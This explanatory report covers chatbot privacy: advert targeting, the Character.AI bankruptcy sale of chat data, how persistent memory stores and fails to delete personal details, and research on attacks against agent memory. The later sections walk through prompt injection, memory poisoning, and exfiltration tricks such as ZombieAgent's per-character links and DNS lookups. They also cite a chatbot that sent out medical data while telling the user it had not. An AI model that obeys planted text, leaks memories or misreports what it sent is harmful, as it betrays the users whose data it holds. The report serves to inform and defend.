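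OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, for US adults on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. It matches adverts to the topic of the conversation and can use past chats, memories and the user's earlier responses to adverts. Users can turn this personalisation off. OpenAI said at launch that it would show no adverts to users it believed to be under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health and politics. It also said advertisers would receive totals of views and clicks, but no chats, memories or personal details.

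A list of excluded topics misses a lot of private material. Meta's list would cover the nurse's union membership but not her dispute with the hospital. Clicking on an advert can also reveal what a conversation was about. If a law firm's advert appears only in conversations about workplace discipline and the nurse clicks on it, the firm can guess what she was discussing. If she then fills in the firm's contact form, the firm also learns her name.

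In a California lawsuit, a ChatGPT user alleges that OpenAI wrongly passed her queries to Meta and Google, much like the tracker leaks described earlier. On 19 August 2026, OpenAI asked Judge Marilyn Huff to dismiss the case. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes the company's argument that she consented to terms under which information about her use, including prompts, "may be disclosed to third parties".

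OpenAI can make this argument without admitting that it sent the queries, because a defendant can argue that a claim would fail even if the alleged facts were true. The argument relies heavily on a general sentence in a document that few people read. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a judge should ask what a reasonable user would understand from a company's disclosures. A user might expect "third parties" to include the firms that host ChatGPT's servers, but not an advertising company that receives a question about a rash.

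### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Some characters on the companion app Character.AI claim to be therapists or doctors. At least seven families have sued the company over suicides or mental harm that they blame on its chatbots. On 12 October 2026, the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware, which lets a company keep operating while a court oversees its debts and any sale. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the company wanted to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets. Disney had agreed to make the opening bid for some of them.

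Later that month, the US Trustee, which oversees bankruptcies for the Justice Department, asked for an independent consumer privacy ombudsman to advise the judge. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia backed the request, according to *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman* (Rijo, 2026). Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that state attorneys general also told the court it needed to address privacy and the protection of minors before the company could sell its data.

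*DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Trustee called Character.AI's privacy policy "ambiguous". The policy allowed the company to transfer personal information if someone bought it. But when asked about privacy, a Character.AI chatbot had said it would not share anything without the user's "explicit permission". The company had updated the policy on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer.

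The date of that update matters because of how US bankruptcy law treats personal data. In 2000, the failed online shop Toysmart tried to sell customer data it had promised never to share, and in 2005 Congress added a rule for such cases. It applies if a company's privacy policy, on the day it files for bankruptcy, forbids the transfer of personally identifiable information to outsiders. The company can then sell that information in only two ways:

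- The sale is consistent with the policy.
- The US Trustee appoints an ombudsman, and the judge holds a hearing, weighs the circumstances and approves the sale. The judge must also find that nobody has shown that the sale would break another law.

Character.AI can argue that the sale is consistent with its policy, which allowed a transfer to a buyer. The states can point to another sentence in the policy, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". They also argue that the sale would break state and federal laws, including one that bars companies from sharing data about children under 13 without a parent's verified permission. If the states can show that the sale would break the law, the judge can't approve it in the second way.

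The rule defines personal information mainly as names, addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers. A chat without these might fall outside the definition, even if a careful reader could work out who wrote it. This gap matters less for Character.AI, because it links each chat to the user's profile.

The court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, and the Trustee chose Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*). She can advise the judge about the likely loss of privacy and ways to reduce it, but she can't block the sale.

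### The auction

On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company set up the day before, to make the opening bid for the platform. The company offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some of Character.AI's debts. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the company would receive $350,000 if another bidder won.

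Character.AI's sale contract required a court order to transfer users' chats without their further consent, and the company's privacy promises would end when the sale closed, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. State attorneys general had proposed nine conditions to protect users, but Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the standard contract that Character.AI offered to bidders.

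Character.AI also asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. Judge Brendan Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder only on condition that the company name the backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

On 23 November, 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, filed their objection to the sale, which the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) summarises. The sale would have covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data included chats about self-harm and eating disorders, internet addresses, and risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. The states read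 the terms as allowing the buyer to ignore deletion requests and resell the data. They asked the court to reject the terms and to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale.

The Consumer Federation of America also warned the judge that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats, according to Rijo (2026) in *What the therapist bot heard*.

Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other value, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. The buyer would get the brand, apps, AI models and user information, including chat histories. Disney would pay $20 million for a permanent,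 non-exclusive licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

Character.AI says that "this transaction is not a sale of user data to a data buyer" and that the transfer is meant to let people keep using their accounts, characters and chats. That would benefit users who want to continue, but the buyer would get the same chats whatever its reasons for buying them. If the states' figures are right, about 19 million US accounts would go to the buyer even if every minor's account were excluded.

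The company also promises not to transfer the accounts of users under 18, or their associated data, to Smirks and Pangs. This meets one of the states' main demands, but the states also wanted to protect chats that adults had written as minors. Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025, so many of the teenagers who wrote such chats are now adults. Accounts of children who gave a false age may also count as adult accounts. Character.AI's announcement gives no details about either group, or about whether the company will delete the data it withholds from Smirks and Pangs.

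Character.AI's models raise a separate problem because they may have been trained on chats that the company can't sell. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the judge should pause the sale until he knows how the company built the models and whether it had a legal right to the data.

The buyer's obligations to the remaining users are also unclear. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that the old privacy policy would bind a buyer unless users agreed to change it. The states interpret the November terms to mean the opposite. Smirks and Pangs says it will maintain Character.AI's privacy standards, but a general commitment is harder to enforce than a condition in the judge's order. In the 2025 bankruptcy sale of the genetic testing company 23andMe, the buyer agreed to keep the existing privacy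 policy and to let customers delete their data.

As of 6 December 2026, Judge Shannon had not approved the sale. He scheduled a hearing on it for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete the sale around 31 December if he approves it.

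## What does persistent memory add to the stored record?

Persistent memory adds a second, much shorter record to a conversation history. The chatbot takes notes about the user, or software compiles a profile from old chats, and the chatbot uses the result in later conversations. A thief who got into the nurse's account could learn from a few lines of a profile that she is in a dispute with her hospital, sleeps badly and wants another job. Without the profile, the thief would have to read months of chats to learn the same things.

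These notes and profiles also have their own deletion rules, and they can bring details into conversations where the user doesn't expect them.

### Three ways to give a chatbot a memory

A conversation doesn't change the model's parameters, so without memory the model starts every chat with no information about the user. Providers get around this by adding text to the prompt. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, describe the simplest arrangement:

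text the model receives = stored memories + the user's new message

The main designs differ in where the stored text comes from.

OpenAI introduced saved notes in ChatGPT in April 2024. If the nurse mentions that she works nights, the system works roughly like this:

1. The model judges that the fact may be useful later and sends a short note, such as "User works night shifts", to a separate program.
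2. The program adds the note to a list under her account.
3. When she starts another chat, the system places the list ahead of her first message.

A note stays the same until someone changes it, so it can go out of date. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asked for dinner recommendations in Singapore and still gets Singapore restaurants after flying home.

Another design lets the assistant search past chats when it needs them. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that users on paid plans can ask Claude what they discussed about a subject. Claude then searches their old chats, adds the relevant passages to the prompt and answers from them. The user can see the search in the conversation. This design doesn't create a new description of the user, so deleting an old chat should also remove it from the search.

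The third design is a background process that writes a profile of the user. OpenAI calls its version "dreaming". The first version, in April 2025, read old chats and supplemented the saved notes. The June 2026 version can work without those notes. It writes a prose account of the user, sorted into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. It also updates the account as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

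According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory can also draw on files in Library and connected services such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. A profile could therefore include information the user never typed into a chat.

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Claude's memory used to be a summary of the user's chats that Anthropic's software updated every 24 hours. In August 2026, Anthropic introduced short topic files that Claude writes during the conversation and the user can open, edit or delete. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* states that Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics unless the user turns this on. Even then, it doesn't save government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status.

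Memory can also give an employer another record to read. Owners of Anthropic's business accounts can't open an employee's memories in the product, but administrators can make data exports that include memory entries.

### What users gain

Memory saves people from repeating themselves, and it can make answers much more specific. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what to buy so that the flash on an underwater camera adjusts automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the user to check which parts fit together. With memory, it takes into account the camera, housing and flashes the user has mentioned before, recommends a particular part and warns that probably no single part will work with both flash models.

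OpenAI's own tests show large improvements in ChatGPT's memory since 2024. The Decoder reports most of the scores, and Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* adds the 2025 figure for preferences.

| What OpenAI tested | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
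| Keeping up with changes over time | Not reported | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These tests reward ChatGPT for using a memory when it should, but they don't measure how often it uses one when it shouldn't. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this on 18 models, using 200 cases in which the stored memories were irrelevant to the question, such as a medical question from someone whose memories were about school. An irrelevant memory distorted the median model's answer in 53% of the cases. In another 200 cases, the question needed a neutral answer, but the memories included the user's beliefs or identity. The median model tilted its answer towards the user in 97% of them.

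The researchers searched for cases that made models fail, so these rates are much higher than users would normally see. But the results show that a model can be good at using memories and still use them when it shouldn't. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on a separate set of questions where memory was useful, while GPT-5.2 was best at ignoring memories that didn't belong.

### What ChatGPT saved about its users

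OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember", but two studies of donated chat histories found that users rarely ask it to remember anything.

Zaman and Hoque, the Rutgers University researchers who found health data in about a fifth of donated chats, also examined 7,051 memory entries from 766 of the donors. For each entry, their software searched the user's last message before ChatGPT saved it for phrases such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings. It found a request in 4.64% of cases, so they concluded that ChatGPT had saved the other 95.36% without being asked.

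In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported that ChatGPT saved 96% of memories unprompted, based on 2,050 memories from users mostly in Europe and the United States. Both studies used key phrases to identify requests to save a memory, so both could miss a request like "From now on, call me Sam". But even if users made five times as many requests as the studies counted, ChatGPT would still have saved about three quarters of the entries unprompted.

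ChatGPT can display a notice when it saves something. When Zaman and Hoque tried this themselves, the notice didn't appear every time.

Some memories went beyond what the user had typed. One person wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". That is a safe guess, but another memory recorded that a user feared failure, particularly about career decisions. Dash and colleagues had a language model compare the memories with each user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of that 9% may have come from uploaded files, which the model couldn't see.

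Dash and colleagues also found health details in ChatGPT's memory for 35% of participants, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save them unless the user asks. The 35% figure is approximate because the model that labelled personal data agreed with human reviewers only 74% of the time.

Zaman and Hoque also argue that memory turns passing symptoms into lasting traits. In one of their examples, which they altered to protect the user, the saved text begins "User experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever". If someone asked about a cough in January, a note like this could still describe them as ill in June. The study's examples show that such notes exist, but it doesn't count them. It also doesn't include the original chats, so the user may really have had the cough for years.

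The study's totals don't suggest that ChatGPT saved symptoms disproportionately. Symptoms were the main health detail in about 3.4% of all conversations but only 1.8% of memory entries. The share with high or extreme privacy risk was almost identical, at 3.62% of conversations and 3.63% of memory entries. Dash and colleagues likewise found that memories about people's inner lives recorded goals and plans far more often than passing feelings.

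Zaman and Hoque probably overstate how many memory entries contain health data. They report 41%, about twice the share for conversations, but they also gave 5,760 of the 7,051 entries the lowest risk score, which their rules reserve for text without personal health data. By that scoring, at most 1,291 entries (18%) could contain personal health data.

The donors exported their data by February 2026, so all of these entries are saved notes from before the June system. Dreaming is designed to pick up details without a request, so the 95% figure doesn't directly apply to it. Outsiders may also find it harder to study because, according to Zaman and Hoque, ChatGPT's data export no longer seems to include memory entries.

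### Five products and two invented people

Jarin and colleagues didn't need anyone's export for *FORGETMENOT*, their November 2026 study of invented users. They created two people with 83 kinds of personal detail in 11 categories, from home address to drug use, and then tested each product in stages:

1. They gave the details to free accounts at ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. Some accounts received ordinary requests, such as help with an email. Others received pasted text that contained phrases like "remember this", followed by a request to summarise or rewrite it.
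2. They questioned the accounts with everything still in place, again after deleting only the chats, and again after deleting both chats and memories.
3. They used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to compare each answer with the correct detail.

The whole test took about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026.

To find out what memory alone held, the researchers deleted the chats, then checked the memory page that users can see, asked "What do you remember about me?" and asked about each detail separately. The table shows how many of the 83 details each method found in the accounts with ordinary requests. The last column gives the average share of answers that still revealed the right detail after the researchers deleted the memories too.

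| Product | Memory page | General question | Specific questions | After full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 17.8% |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 3.7% |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 10.4% |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 2.1% |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 15.4% |

ChatGPT's memory page showed 33 of the 83 details (39.8%), while specific questions drew out 59 (71.1%). At least 26 of those 59 details were missing from the page. A user who checked the page and found nothing about an illness could wrongly conclude that ChatGPT no longer stored it.

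The 71.1% counts a detail if ChatGPT gave it even once. The researchers asked each question several times, and only 35% of ChatGPT's answers contained the right detail. Someone who asked once about each of the 83 details would have got about 29 right answers. The gap still matters, because one correct answer about something unusual is enough to show that the information was there.

It is less clear where the missing details were. Jarin and colleagues attribute them to internal memory that users can't see, which fits OpenAI's statement that the summary page may leave things out. But some may have come from the deleted chats, if OpenAI's systems hadn't finished removing them. OpenAI was also introducing the new dreaming system to free accounts at about that time, so the figures may reflect a mix of the old and new versions of ChatGPT's memory.

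With pasted text, the share of details clearly stored rose for every product except Replika. It rose most for Copilot, from 39.8% to 65.1%. Claude saved no names, phone numbers or similar identifiers from ordinary requests, but it saved half of those in the pasted text. People often paste emails that happen to include "remember to", and an attacker could exploit the same weakness deliberately.

### Deleting a memory

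A ChatGPT user may have to delete one fact from several places. OpenAI tells users to remove the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned the fact, then check the memory summary, other chats, archived chats, Library files and connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" option only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up. Turning memory off doesn't delete any chats, and if the user turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats.

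Before Anthropic's August change, deleting a chat also removed its contribution to Claude's summary within 24 hours. Now memories remain after the user deletes the chat they came from, so the user has to delete them separately. Anthropic says users can now see everything Claude remembers. The *FORGETMENOT* results for Claude, including the 2.1%, predate this change.

For the deletion test, Jarin and colleagues cleared the chats and memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. ChatGPT's 17.8% is a simple average of four results, from two kinds of account and two kinds of question:

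(26.7% + 6.4% + 28.3% + 9.9%) ÷ 4 ≈ 17.8%

Direct questions produced the two higher results, and prompts designed to draw the details out indirectly produced the lower ones. When the researchers deleted only the chats, the same average was about 31% for ChatGPT and 13% for Claude. Also deleting the memories therefore reduced the leakage by about two fifths for ChatGPT and five sixths for Claude.

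Some of the data may still have been within a deletion period after only 48 hours. OpenAI warned on its help page in June 2026 that deletions can take time to reach all its systems and that it might keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

The 30-day period doesn't fully explain the result, though, because OpenAI says it keeps those logs for safety and debugging, not for answering questions. Slow deletion could also explain it, or the researchers may have missed a copy. They describe clearing ChatGPT's chats and its list of saved memories, but don't mention a separate step to clear the profile that dreaming creates.

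Some of the right answers may also have been guesses, because a detail such as gender or relationship status has only a few likely values. The researchers do not report testing control accounts that were never given the details, which would have shown how often a chatbot guesses correctly. Guessing is a poor explanation for the more unusual details that ChatGPT revealed after deletion, such as ulcerative colitis and an approved H-1B work visa.

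Grading errors matter most for the lowest scores. GPT-4.1's grades matched those of human reviewers on 99% of a sample of 500 answers, so grading errors can't account for ChatGPT's 17.8%. But they could account for all of Claude's leakage in the accounts with ordinary requests, which was 0.6% for direct questions and 0.3% for indirect ones. They are less likely to explain Claude's 5.0% for direct questions in the pasted-text accounts.

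Two invented people are also too few for a reliable ranking. After deletion, Copilot revealed details in 23.8% of its answers to direct questions in the accounts with ordinary requests, but in 1.9% in the pasted-text accounts, even though it had stored more in those accounts. A delay in processing one account's deletion could produce a difference like that. The study is much better evidence that deleted details can come back than of which product is safest. Repeating the test after 31 days, with control accounts, would settle most of these doubts.

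### When a detail reaches the wrong person

Zaman and Hoque explain the harm of memory with *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. On this view, people share information under the rules of a particular setting, and sending it somewhere those rules don't allow violates their privacy. For example, a patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist, but not to send the same results to the patient's employer.

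The theory is harder to apply when a chatbot repeats something to the user who told it. Zaman and Hoque argue that people who ask about a symptom expect the detail to stay in that chat, so saving it breaks the terms on which they gave it. But nobody new has received the information, and many users want this kind of recall. People also haven't had long to develop shared expectations about what a chatbot should remember, so it is hard to say which rule the provider has broken.

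The case is much clearer when an AI agent sends the detail to someone else. Jarin and colleagues tested this with Gemini, the only one of the five products that would send an email without further help. They left its memory on and gave it prompts meant to draw out particular details. They counted a detail as leaked only if it appeared in the delivered email but not in the current conversation, so it must have come from memory.

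Gemini revealed the detail in 31.9% of these tests. It revealed 59 of the 83 details at least once, including a home address, a mother's maiden name and medical treatment after a miscarriage. It revealed identifiers such as passport numbers much less often, at a rate of about 10%. A filter that looks for ID numbers would therefore miss most of the details people would most want to keep private.

The researchers present this as a demonstration that such leaks can happen. They designed their prompts to cause leaks, so the result doesn't mean that a third of ordinary Gemini emails contain private memories.

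In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) applied contextual integrity to more ordinary tasks. They gave models the memories of invented users and asked for messages in which some details were necessary and others didn't belong. If the nurse asked for a letter to her landlord, for example, her income might be relevant but her disciplinary case would not be. The worst models disclosed up to 69% of the details they should have left out.

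GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, did far better on a single task, wrongly disclosing only 0.1% of the details. Over 40 tasks, the share rose to 9.6%, because different messages revealed different details. An agent that writes dozens of messages a week could therefore reveal much more about its user than it would in a test of one message.

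## How can attackers steal or alter what an AI agent remembers?

An attacker can put text where an AI agent will read it, and the agent may then reveal what it remembers or save something false. This doesn't require breaking into the provider or stealing a password. *Prompt injection* is text placed in a page, file or message that an AI system wrongly follows as an instruction. *Memory poisoning* means planting false or hostile content in an AI system's persistent memory, where it can influence conversations weeks later.

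Prompt injection works because a language model receives everything, including the user's request, the saved memories and a stranger's email, as one long text. The model has to infer which parts are instructions. Providers train models to give outside text less authority, but this doesn't always work.

The risk is greatest when an agent has private data, reads text that strangers can write, and can send data out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker has little to steal if the agent has no private data, and no way to receive it if the agent can't send anything out. Persistent memory makes the combination more dangerous because it brings old private details into new conversations and can keep a hostile instruction stored until a conversation where it can do harm.

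### How a planted memory leaks data

Suppose the nurse has connected an agent to her email so it can find messages about her disciplinary case. An attack could work like this:

1. An attacker sends her an email that contains extra text in white letters on a white background. She can't see it, but the agent reads it when she asks for a summary of her inbox.
2. The agent treats the hidden text as an instruction and saves a note that looks like one of her own preferences.
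3. Three weeks later, she starts a new conversation about her appeal. The system adds the note to the prompt along with her real memories.
4. The agent follows the note, collects details of her case and sends them to the attacker.
5. It then answers her question, so she notices nothing unusual.

Deleting the email after the second step wouldn't help, because the note is stored separately. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a set of tests for this kind of attack, uses notes that do nothing until the user discusses a sensitive subject such as health, tax or a legal problem. The attacker therefore receives data when it is most likely to be valuable.

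### Demonstrations on ChatGPT

In November 2025, the security company Tenable published *HackedGPT*, which describes seven weaknesses in ChatGPT. Three let the researchers send it hostile text through a comment under a blog post, a website built to appear in ChatGPT's search results, or a link that submitted a prompt when someone clicked it. The other four let them get past a check on links, pass instructions to the main model, hide those instructions from the user, and save them in memory.

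OpenAI had tried to contain the problem by having a separate model read web pages without access to the user's memories. Tenable's researchers made that model end its answer with an instruction, which the main model followed because the answer was now part of the conversation. In one demonstration, ChatGPT saved a memory that made it leak private information with every later reply.

Tenable worked with OpenAI to fix some of the weaknesses, but several could still be exploited in GPT-5, then the latest model. The memory demonstration used the older GPT-4o. Tenable reports only its own tests and no attacks on real users.

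Radware, another security company, reported a set of flaws called ZombieAgent to OpenAI on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. By then OpenAI had added several restrictions. ChatGPT could no longer add data to a link, use memory in a chat after using a connector, or open an attacker's links from memory. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains how its researchers got around all three:

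- They supplied a ready-made link for each letter and digit. ChatGPT could spell out stolen text by opening the links in order, without changing any of them.
- They reversed the order of the tools. ChatGPT couldn't use a connector and then memory, but it could read memory and then use a connector.
- They kept the links in an email, and used memory only to tell ChatGPT to read it.

The victim had to share a malicious file with ChatGPT only once. ChatGPT then saved one rule to follow the instructions in the attacker's email before every answer and another to remember any sensitive information the victim mentioned. The researchers also altered a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice. In another version, ChatGPT collected addresses from the victim's inbox, and the attacker's server sent the same malicious email to each address.

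OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* states that "incidents of data theft had already occurred" before the fix. Radware's report doesn't support this, since it describes only the researchers' demonstrations and names no victims. Radware's 8 January announcement (Radware, 2026) describes what the flaw "could" do. An AI system generated the OECD text and may have mistaken successful demonstrations for real thefts. Real thefts could have gone unnoticed, but the OECD entry isn't good evidence that any occurred.

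In March 2026, Check Point Research described a hidden way to send data out of ChatGPT. The flaw was in the workspace where ChatGPT runs code, not in its memory. The workspace blocked ordinary internet connections but still allowed DNS lookups, which find the numerical address for a website's name. An attacker could get ChatGPT to hide data in the names it looked up, and the lookups would carry it to the attacker's server.

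The victim only had to paste in a malicious prompt, perhaps advertised as a way to unlock paid features, or open a customised version of ChatGPT with the instructions built in. In one demonstration, a "personal doctor" chatbot sent out a patient's name and its medical assessment while telling the user that it hadn't sent the data anywhere. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished fixing it on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News reports no evidence that anyone exploited it.

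The clearest real-world use of memory poisoning so far is advertising. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one sends the user's AI assistant a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These were attempts, and the count doesn't show how many assistants saved the instruction. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), which is AI-generated, misreports the figure as "over 50 companies".

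### Extracting other users' records

An attacker can also try to get an agent to reveal its stored memories. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested an attack called MEXTRA on a medical agent that answers clinicians' questions about patient records and on an online shopping agent. Each agent had 200 past requests in its memory. The attacker could only type requests, like any other user, but all users shared the same memory.

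Some AI agents handle a new request by finding the most similar old ones and adding them to the prompt as examples. In the MEXTRA attack, the attacker asks the agent to output those examples in a form that suits its normal work. For instance, the attacker asks a shopping agent that can't write free text to enter them in the shop's search box. Thirty attack prompts extracted 50 past requests from a medical agent and 26 from the shopping agent. Without the instruction about output form, the shopping agent revealed only six.

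The medical agent found similar requests by comparing their spelling. When the researchers had it compare meanings instead, the number of extracted requests fell from 50 to between 20 and 27 in the results reported for two of the comparison models. The attack extracted more records from larger memories, but a smaller share of them. It extracted 31 records from a memory of 50 and 59 from a memory of 500.

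The attack wouldn't work this way on services such as ChatGPT and Claude, which keep each user's memory separate. But Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, found that an attacker can get around this separation by running an outside tool that the victim's agent uses, such as a weather service. The attacker uses the tool's reply to instruct the agent to send back whatever it finds in memory. Later replies contain only a topic, such as diabetes, and the agent looks up related memories and sends them to the tool. The tool keeps changing the topic to retrieve more memories.

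In simulations with medical conversations and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the attack extracted 80% of the records when the agent could use the tool without limit, and 47% when users triggered the tool only 20 times. In another test, a user triggered the tool once, and the attack saved an instruction in long-term memory that restarted the attack in later conversations. Over the next 200 everyday questions, it extracted 76.5% of the records when the questions were close in subject to the saved instruction, and 42% when they were less similar.

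This attacker needs much more access than MEXTRA's, because they must control a tool that the victim's agent trusts. The attack could also arouse suspicion, because in the test without limits the agent properly answered only 61.5% of the user's requests. Still, the attack extracted more than half of the records in most tests on two commercial agent platforms, Dify and Coze, where the researchers used their own agents and data.

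### Planting false memories

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough of that year's poisoning studies, assumes a weaker attacker, who controls only a document that the user gives to an AI system. The attacker can't see the model's settings, the user's memories or the later conversation.

The researchers used one language model to write attacks and another to explain why the attacks failed, and repeated this until they had a template that worked across many documents. They tested the template on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. The documents included news articles, legal filings and computer code. In 500 pairs the false memory was a preference, belief or similar detail, and in 200 it concerned how an agent should act. The table shows the results when the model decided what to save. The last column covers later tasks on a related subject, after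 the system had retrieved the memory.

| Model | Saved a false preference or belief | Saved a false instruction about actions | Acted on the instruction once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

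An attack succeeds only if every stage does:

chance of success = chance of saving × chance of retrieval × chance of use

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and instructions about actions, multiplying the three rates gives about 4% (6.5% × 94% × 60%). In the researchers' own calculation, the full attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases for actions and 41% to 74% for preferences and beliefs, depending on the model. Success never exceeded 5% when the later request was on an unrelated subject.

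The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. These figures overstate the risk because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, but they show that the results aren't limited to simulated products. All six models now have newer versions, which may behave differently.

An agent's vulnerability depends on the design of its memory as well as on its model. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna by adding one hostile instruction to a tool's result and tracking its effects. With an attack tuned to each system, the agent later carried out the attacker's goal at least once in 30% to 71% of runs. Sometimes it also saved its own harmful action as a new memory, which created another copy of the instruction.

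The effect was much weaker when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. The agent followed the attacker's goal in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none on one system. On the worst-affected system, though, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs. Tests that start with an empty memory may therefore exaggerate the danger to long-standing users. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly attributes an earlier attack's reported success rate of over 95% at planting memories largely to idealised conditions.

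*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences and found that poisoned memories changed their answers in the attacker's favour in 55% to 67% of cases. Poisoned content did more damage when it arrived through tools or other agents than when it came from the user's own messages.

### Agents that keep files on the user's computer

Agents such as OpenClaw, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run on the user's computer. They often keep transcripts, memories and access keys there in ordinary files, so malware that can read the user's files can copy all three without prompt injection.

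In February 2026, the security company Hudson Rock reported that an infostealer had taken an OpenClaw user's agent files, including an access token and notes on how the agent should behave. The malware seems to have collected them in a general search for sensitive files. Okta found a related problem on a larger scale in August, when it identified Anthropic session tokens in stolen data. Neither case shows how often thieves take the transcripts and memories themselves.

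Attackers can also hide malware in shared code that programmers download. In May 2026, the security company Socket reported that TrapDoor, malware that steals cryptocurrency, had affected 34 packages of such code. Yang and colleagues cite that report among recent warnings that hostile text can have a lasting effect on agents.

Someone who steals an agent's key may be able to do whatever the agent could, which goes further than reading a stolen transcript of what the user and agent have done. If the nurse's agent had permission to send email, someone with its key could write to the hospital in her name or delete messages that support her appeal. Anyone who can change the agent's files could also add a false memory, which the agent might then act on. Deleting old transcripts wouldn't cancel a stolen key, so the nurse would have to revoke it at each connected service.

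The security company BeyondTrust found that an attacker could steal the access token Codex used for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The attacker could hide commands in the name of a code branch, a separate working version of a project, and those commands could steal the token when Codex started a task on that branch. The Hacker News reports that the token gave read and write access to the victim's entire codebase, so a thief could have altered software that other people use. BeyondTrust reported the flaw in December 2025, and OpenAI fixed it by 5 February 2026. The flaw was in Codex's cloud service, but a token stolen from a local file would give the same access.

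### Defences for memory

*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups defences by whether they act when the agent saves a memory, when it retrieves one, or just before a memory affects a decision. The easiest defence at the saving stage is to tell the model not to save things just because a document asks it to. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, a simple warning like this barely helped GPT-5.5, which still saved 94.6% of the false preferences and beliefs.

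A carefully optimised warning reduced this rate to 1.2%. But when the researchers redesigned the attack with knowledge of the warning, the rate rose to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and from 6.2% to 64.6% for Kimi K2.6. It stayed at zero for Claude and Gemini. A warning that works well on one model can therefore fail on another, and tests against a fixed attack can overstate its strength.

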